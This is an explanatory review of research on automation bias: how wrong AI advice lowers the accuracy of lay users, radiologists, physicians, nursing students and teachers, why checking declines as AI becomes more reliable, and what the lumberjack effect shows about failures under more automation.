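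Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they do, the change might be an improvement, because many of the extra answers would be correct. Even on these questions, newer models did better than the one in the experiments. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got the hardest question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

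### Errors that nobody planted

The wrong advice in these experiments was artificial, since one team scripted it and the other searched for questions that would produce it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied mistakes that AI models made without such prompting. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled the work of checking AI systems, such as deciding whether a model had lied or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three or more raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

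In one form of assistance, the model Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose among them. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% with it. But the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items that it got right. The loss was more than twice the gain, but Sonnet was right on about two thirds of the items, so the two nearly cancelled out.

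In another form of assistance, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Showing people several answers rarely helped them notice a mistake. On a set of lie-detection tasks, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and an alternative was right, raters who chose one of the listed answers picked the correct one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. When raters judged detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions.

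Shi and colleagues describe these results as observational comparisons, not estimates of what the assistance caused. The assisted and unassisted judgments came from separate studies, and the records don't establish that people were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Shi and colleagues also sorted the items by whether the model's answer was right when it worked alone, but that answer was not always the advice a rater saw.

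On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted raters. Sonnet's assistance lowered accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points, and poorer advice may explain part of that drop. On another set, about bias and fairness, both forms of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The size of the overall effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with Shaw and Nave's randomised results.

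### Would people do the same in ordinary use?

All three teams studied AI with unusually high error rates. The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, nearly always in those of Marcoccia and colleagues, and about a third of the time in the data of Shi and colleagues, who deliberately picked tasks that are hard for models. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been wrong only 5% of the time, and participants had reacted to each answer as they did in the first experiment, participants would have solved about 69% of the puzzles, far more than the 45.8% they solved alone.

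A high error rate in an experiment could also make participants more cautious than people are in everyday life, if they notice the errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Experiments with high error rates might therefore understate how readily people accept an occasional wrong answer from an AI that they have rarely seen make mistakes.

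But people are probably more likely to accept wrong advice on the trick puzzles than in everyday use, because the puzzles' wrong answers are tempting by design, whereas some everyday errors, such as an impossible date, are easy to reject. Still, people can fall for false answers even when they start out confident of the right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot disputed answers that students had got right and felt 95% sure of on average. It changed their minds 42% of the time when it could converse with them, and 17% when it only stated its answer.

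Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn how reliable an AI is, which the other experiments gave them little chance to do. Each student discussed five questions with a chatbot that was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth question, it always argued for a false answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

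| Students who accepted the final false answer | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust the chatbot that had misled them. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right every time (38% versus 48%, a difference within chance). In an earlier version of the experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as less accurate than the always-right one but followed both equally often.

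The exact percentages wouldn't apply to an ordinary assistant, because Jones and colleagues had told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. People probably need feedback with an ordinary assistant too, but outside the laboratory it is often slow or missing. Someone who follows bad advice may hear nothing about a tax return for a year, or may never find out why a job application failed.

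Participants in these experiments risked only cents, and people with more to lose would probably try harder. But rewards combined with immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, while money without feedback had a much smaller effect in the work of Marcoccia and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that high stakes alone may not be enough when people can't tell how well they are doing.

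Ordinary users can look things up, which is a large advantage over many of these participants. Jones and colleagues told students not to use outside sources, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. In a survey of about 1,000 people reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. Only 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did.

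Records of real conversations are less encouraging than the survey. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies that users had sent after a chatbot made a claim or recommendation they could have checked. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The figure misses people who opened another website without mentioning it, so the true rate of checking is probably higher. It also includes people who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, and so relied on the same system that may have made the mistake. The records don't show which answers were wrong, but if users questioned right and wrong answers equally often, about 71% of the wrong ones went unchallenged in the conversation.

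## How does wrong AI advice change the decisions of trained professionals?

Trained professionals make worse decisions when AI gives them wrong advice. Experience in their field reduced this effect in some experiments, but a course in using AI did not prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a professional's answer with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

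| Correct ratings | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice. No group rated the scans without advice, so the figures don't show how much wrong advice lowered their normal accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the scans correctly by themselves, for example, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 20.

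Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right (2.6 points between the top and bottom rows) but a large difference when it was wrong (25.7 points). A hospital could easily overlook this. If an AI were wrong in one case in 20, and radiologists reacted as they did here, the very experienced would rate 80.5% of all scans correctly and the inexperienced 76.7%. The overall gap would be only 3.8 points, although the inexperienced would be right less than half as often as the very experienced when the AI was wrong.

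The radiologists also made false overrides: all three groups replaced about one in five correct suggestions with a wrong rating.

### Findings the AI invents and cancers it misses

Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (title shortened), a study of brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features of the blood vessels as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63.3% of the time without AI and only 23.3% of the time with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. But each percentage comes from 30 readings by about three people, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's influence could have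 changed the result.

When an AI misses a cancer, the professional reading the images may miss it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of such errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

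Unlike the mammogram experiment, this one also tested the same readers without the AI, and it shows a loss of 32 points from their unaided performance. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample.

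### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

One response to such results is to teach professionals about AI's weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

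Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings that supported and opposed each one, picking the most likely diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

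| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the right-hand column had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole 11.6-point unadjusted difference in reasoning scores came from the other three cases, where the gap would be about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 33 points on a case with a planted error.

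The physicians could choose whether to open the recommendations, and no one hid from them that language models make mistakes. They had also taken a course that taught them to evaluate such output critically, but they still performed worse. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 33 points, or more. In a follow-up trial, trained physicians scored higher when a warning signal accompanied the recommendations, so the course had left room for improvement.

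The trial also had no group without AI. It compared good advice with partly bad advice, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that is wrong in half of cases is worse than no chatbot.

### Nurses and nursing students

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) compared judgments made with and without AI. The 462 participants each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Some cases came with no AI help, some with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, some with notes highlighting relevant data, and some with both.

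Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% is possible if performance means the difference between a person's concern for emergency patients and for stable ones. A fall of 100% would erase that difference, and a larger fall would mean more concern about the stable patients. That fits the report by Morey and colleagues that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and non-emergencies for emergencies.

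Misleading predictions from the AI made participants fail on cases they would otherwise have got right. The algorithm struggled with cases that people working alone handled easily, so it had seemed that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so participants could have noticed the problem. In some cases the highlighted data did not support the AI's prediction, but according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), this had very little influence on people's concern. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". In a separate experiment with biased AI predictions, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference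 that could be due to chance.

This research included 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and only 12 licensed nurses, though people often call it a study of nurses. It is therefore better evidence about trainees than about experienced staff. The percentages also cover only the best and worst predictions, so a hospital can't use them to estimate the effect of a typical one.

### When physicians could learn from the results

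In the previous section's experiments, immediate feedback taught students to distrust a chatbot that had misled them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians less obvious feedback. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

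The classification was meaningless, because patients in both groups had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and only 56% of those labeled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

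The physicians' choices helped to hide the mistake. They treated more of the "high" patients, so more of those patients got better. At the treatment rates above, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, against 48% of the "low" patients, so the labels would appear to work. To see that they didn't, a physician had to compare recovery between "high" and "low" patients among only those who were treated. If physicians had treated the "low" patients as often as the "high" ones, about five more of each physician's 30 "low" patients would have recovered.

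In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone. Physicians again generally trusted the classification, and they failed to realise that the drug was useless.

An earlier version of the task with anonymous internet users had produced the same pattern. Medical knowledge could not have helped with an invented disease, so the experiments tested only whether physicians learn better than other people from evidence that contradicts an AI. Vinas and colleagues found no sign that they do. Physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was also did not predict how they gave out the drug.

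### Is the problem AI, or any advice?

None of these experiments shows that professionals defer to AI more than they would to a colleague. Sánchez cites one in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. People may rely on advice when they are unsure, whatever its source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the same question outside medicine, with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and gave the grade they thought it deserved. The suggestion was always either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

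The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own grade and the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Label: colleague | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The raw difference was 0.20 points (14%), and it rose to 0.30 points (22%, the figure in the paper's abstract) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the grade was lenient, thinking that an AI had given it made no significant difference.

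The teachers' grades missed the fair one mainly for reasons other than the AI label. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. Yet those who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. The AI label added a fraction of a point. Some of the remaining distance may reflect teachers' own ideas about marking, since no group graded the work without a suggestion.

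Deference to the harsh AI grade was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou calls the pattern "counterintuitive and concerning", because schools might expect their most technologically confident staff to be the best at catching AI errors. The paper is more cautious, because some of the estimates overlap and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

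The label mattered only when the grade was harsh. Megalokonomou suggests this is because people take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI, but the evidence is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. They also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. When asked how willing they were to let AI grade students' work, they averaged about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Like the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message, many teachers acted on a machine's output despite expressing little trust in it.

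Goulas and colleagues propose using the same experimental design in justice, finance and hiring. The present results come from medicine and teaching, so applying them to lawyers, judges, auditors or financial analysts is an extrapolation, and these jobs differ in how easily an answer can be checked. An auditor can often trace a doubtful figure to an invoice within minutes, while a radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy, and a judge setting a sentence may have no correct answer to compare with. Evidence is missing within medical imaging too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan.

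### What does expertise protect against?

Professionals can most easily reject a wrong answer when they know enough to reach a different one. This probably explains why the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often.

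Wrong AI advice may harm novices' decisions even if correct advice does little to help them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students at an early stage of training. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. Liu and colleagues, however, describe a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly increased the chance of a correct decision, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy to below the participants' baseline.

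Researchers cannot randomly assign experience, so the differences between juniors and seniors in these comparisons may have other causes. Senior radiologists learned to read scans before AI tools were common, and may be warier of them for that reason. If so, seniority might protect less against wrong advice once radiologists who trained with AI become senior, even if regular use does not erode their skills.

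Wrong AI advice sometimes misleads experts too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Morey and colleagues conclude from their own and others' research that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Professional screening readers found far fewer cancers when the AI flagged nothing, although they could find most of the same cancers without it.

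The teachers are a clearer example because the checklist had already supplied the expertise. To give a fair grade, they only had to count the correct answers and be willing to overrule the AI's suggested grade. More training in the subject will not help a professional who defers to the AI at that last step, and the trial of trained physicians suggests that training about AI may not be enough either.

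Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored so far below GPT-4 alone. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. If they dismissed correct suggestions, the same expertise that helps a radiologist resist wrong advice led these physicians to reject some good advice.

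### A trial in working hospitals

All of the experiments above took place outside ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a chatbot in two busy hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Before the appointment, the chatbot asked the patient about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. A randomly chosen third of the patients saw the specialist without using the chatbot.

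Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone (3.14 minutes against 4.41). To look for signs that the specialists were adopting whatever the chatbot proposed, Tao and colleagues tested whether a statistical classifier could tell their notes on chatbot patients from their notes on other patients. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

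This trial is the best evidence that doctors do not copy AI advice as soon as they have it. Tao and colleagues call it "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content", but the trial supports only a weaker conclusion.

The specialists had to read the report on the patient's phone because the researchers wanted to prevent direct copying into the notes. A hospital that put the same text into its records system, with a button to accept it, might get a different result.

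In a later comparison of 576 cases, the chatbot's reports substantially agreed with the specialists' notes in 66% to 71% of them, depending on the type of information, and disagreed in only 3% to 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank. If a chatbot usually proposes what the doctor would have written anyway, the notes will look the same whether the doctor thinks independently or follows the report.

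Tao and colleagues also did not report planting any errors. If 3% of the reports contained a serious mistake and specialists accepted every one, about 41 of the 1,380 patients who used the chatbot would be affected, probably too few to change the overall character of the notes. In the comparison of reports and notes, each accepted mistake would count as agreement.

The doctors' opinions suggest that the reports did influence their thinking. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The suggested diagnoses may have helped doctors reach the same conclusions faster, which would fit both the shorter consultations and the unchanged notes.

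### From planted errors to real patients

The experiments with planted errors show how wrong advice affects decisions, but not how often professionals will receive wrong advice at work. The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammogram cases after the first ten, in half of the physicians' cases and in all of the teachers' cases. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammogram experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

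Suppose that wrong advice lowers a clinician's accuracy by 32 percentage points, roughly the loss among the screening readers, but the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. Wrong advice would then cause about six extra mistakes per 1,000 cases. If the AI raised accuracy by one percentage point in the other 98%, it would prevent about ten. A hospital might still reject the AI if the six were missed cancers and the ten were minor errors. This is why Morey and colleagues want hospitals to examine an AI's failures separately instead of averaging them with its successes.

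Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real AI errors, which might occur in the same cases that doctors find difficult.

The small samples add to the uncertainty. Ten screening readers, 27 radiologists and 44 physicians gave hundreds of answers between them, but extra answers from the same person are weak evidence of how other people would behave. The teacher experiment had more than 1,300 participants, but each answered only one question, and the reward was half a euro to charity.

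The cases were simulated, so no patient could be harmed. A radiologist responsible for a real woman's diagnosis has more reason to be careful, but may also have 60 more scans to read before the end of a shift, which the participants did not. The experiments do not show which of these opposing pressures is stronger.

To learn how wrong AI advice affects real patients, researchers have to wait for an AI to make mistakes and then find out what happened to the people affected, because giving doctors wrong advice on purpose would be unethical. A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which the first reading had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The AI may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers, but the rate of cancers between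 screenings was no higher than without it.

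## Do people check less as AI becomes more reliable?

People probably do check AI output less as it becomes more reliable, but there is little good evidence on how much less. The amount matters because the accountancy firm's better AI did more harm than its old one only if the reviewers' detection rate fell from 70% to below 25%. There are three reasons to expect some fall. Checking takes effort and seldom finds anything when errors are rare. People come to trust a system after a run of correct outputs. And people looking for something rare often miss it when it appears.

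### Why checking stops paying

The economic argument comes from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they found that keeping reviewers attentive costs much more as an AI becomes more reliable, because the reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already correct.

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every correct result. Checking a result costs her $1 worth of effort and always reveals an error, which she then corrects. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check changes one result in ten, so a $10 bonus makes each check worth $1 to her on average. She will bother only if the bonus is higher than that. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check changes one result in 100, and the bonus has to exceed $100. In general, she checks only if

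bonus > cost of a check / (error rate × chance that a check catches the error)

The firm's costs rise even faster than the bonus, because it also pays for all the results that the AI got right by itself.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct result | Bonuses paid for each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on how many results are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Under more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for overall accuracy, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit.

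The condition that pay depends only on correct results matters. A firm that keeps the AI's original output could instead pay just over $100 for each genuine correction, which would average about $1 per output at a 1% error rate. Yin and colleagues propose a related solution in which the firm plants errors. If it plants them in 5% of outputs, a bonus of just over $20 for each one corrected makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer, however rarely the AI fails. This works only if the reviewer can't tell the planted errors from the real ones.

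Professionals also have reasons other than bonuses to check AI output. If a missed error could cost a lawyer $50,000 in lost business, a check that costs $1 is worth making until the AI's error rate falls below 0.002%. The model therefore predicts that checking will decline most steeply in routine work, where a single error costs the reviewer little even if it costs a client a lot.

It also matters whether reviewers can tell where the errors are likely to be. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of its outputs, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. The reviewer can ignore the rest, and a bonus of just over $10 for each correct result in that tenth is enough to motivate checking.

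The decline in checking may be sudden. With a $10 bonus, the reviewer in the example checks everything if the AI's error rate is 10.1% and nothing if it is 9.9%, so that improvement raises the number of escaped errors from zero to 99 per 1,000 outputs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a more detailed model, in which workers choose between doing a task themselves and giving it to an AI, with or without checking the result. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors may make opposite choices. This can happen even if neither is biased or mistaken about the AI, because checking takes the worker's own effort while the employer bears much of the losses from errors.

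An employer who expects people to check less as AI becomes more reliable may not want the most reliable AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) used a model to show that an employer who needs human effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

### What a run of correct outputs teaches

The reviewer in the example knows the AI's error rate, but most people have to estimate it from experience. Someone who starts with no idea of the rate could reasonably use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 22 after 20 correct outputs in a row and about 1 in 102 after 100. Checking less after 100 correct outputs is therefore a sensible response to the evidence.

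A user's own experience can make an AI seem more reliable than it is, though. If each output has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, about 36% of users will get no errors in their first 50 outputs. Errors that users don't notice also look like successes, so someone who has stopped checking may think every output is correct, whatever the true error rate, and become more confident that checking is unnecessary.

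Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and some described checking its work less as it proved reliable. One examined the system's work at first but later relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Experimental evidence suggests that people learn from an AI's record, but perhaps less than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants who had seen an AI tool fail on five out of ten diagrams bid an average of only 6 cents less to use it than those who had seen it fail on one. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, so the difference would have been 20 cents if participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate. However, they had to write their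 own instructions for the tool, so they may have had good reason to expect different results. The bids also measure willingness to use an AI, not willingness to accept its output unchecked.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that people can learn from errors only if they find out about them. People's trust in AI should therefore follow its reliability most closely in work where errors soon become obvious, such as code that fails to run.

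### Why rare errors are hard to see

Better pay or a warning might persuade reviewers to look at every output, but they would still have to notice the errors. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target among other objects are much more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff also miss rare targets more often, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare. Haste may explain some of the misses, since people can catch some of them when they get a chance to correct their last answer.

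This differs from the fading attention that Bainbridge described in control rooms. Those operators watched for signals that might come and go, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. AI output usually stays on the screen too, so reviewing it is more like reading scans than watching gauges. Breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers added to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months.

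The effect can be large enough to cancel out a big reduction in errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the detection of AI errors followed the same pattern, people would miss 0.8 errors per 1,000 outputs from an AI that made 10, and 1.1 from an AI that made 1.5. The second AI would do slightly more harm despite making 85% fewer errors.

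These figures describe how often each kind of item appeared, not how often the players found anything illegal. Similarly, a reviewer could stay alert to the AI's common errors, such as misspelt names, and still overlook a kind of error that she sees once a year.

Rewards can help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found them faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

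These experiments all used images, while much AI output is text or numbers. The effect probably carries over best to reviewers who skim a document for anything that looks wrong. An auditor who compares every figure with its source is not really searching for errors, so their rarity should matter less to her as long as she keeps comparing the figures.

### Is more automation the same as more reliable automation?

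Many older studies cover what happens as machines take over more of a job. How much a system takes over is called its degree of automation, which is low if the system only gathers information, higher if it recommends an action, and highest if it also carries the action out. Reliability is a separate measure of how often the system gets its part right. A spelling checker does little and may be very reliable, while an AI agent that runs a whole marketing campaign does a lot and may often fail.

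In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the results within each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. People tended to perform better with more automation while the system worked (0.51), but worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

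The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also recommended or took actions. In these experiments, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these findings are weak evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their field. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect.

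In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment in a simulated nuclear power plant. Professional operators followed test procedures either manually or with one of three levels of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it seemed to improve their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

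Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working, so there was no reason to expect better support to make the operators worse at handling the fault. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that it tested awareness by having operators identify which readings were important, not report what the readings were. The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

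The reply's argument about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But the reply does not provide the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it doesn't show that people check less as AI becomes more reliable, because it concerns the degree of automation. When the accountancy firm bought a more accurate AI to classify expenses, it increased reliability without changing the degree of automation. Letting the AI pay the expenses as well would increase the degree of automation. Firms often do both at once, so a decline in checking after such an upgrade could have either cause.

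### The experiment with 181 recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's reliability directly. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could tell which decisions were right. One group had no AI. He told the others that their AI's recommendations were right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. Recruiters learned whether they had been right on the first 12 applications but not on the other 32, and the results come from those 32. They could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

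Adding the paper's estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI gives these figures:

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Over 99% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The second row is the best direct evidence that people check less when an AI is more reliable. Recruiters spent 38% less time on each application when the AI was 85% accurate than when it was 75% accurate, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

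But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people more careful, rather than the 85% AI making them careless. Raising accuracy from 85% to over 99% made no difference to the time, so the time spent did not fall steadily as the AI improved. Recruiters also had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups.

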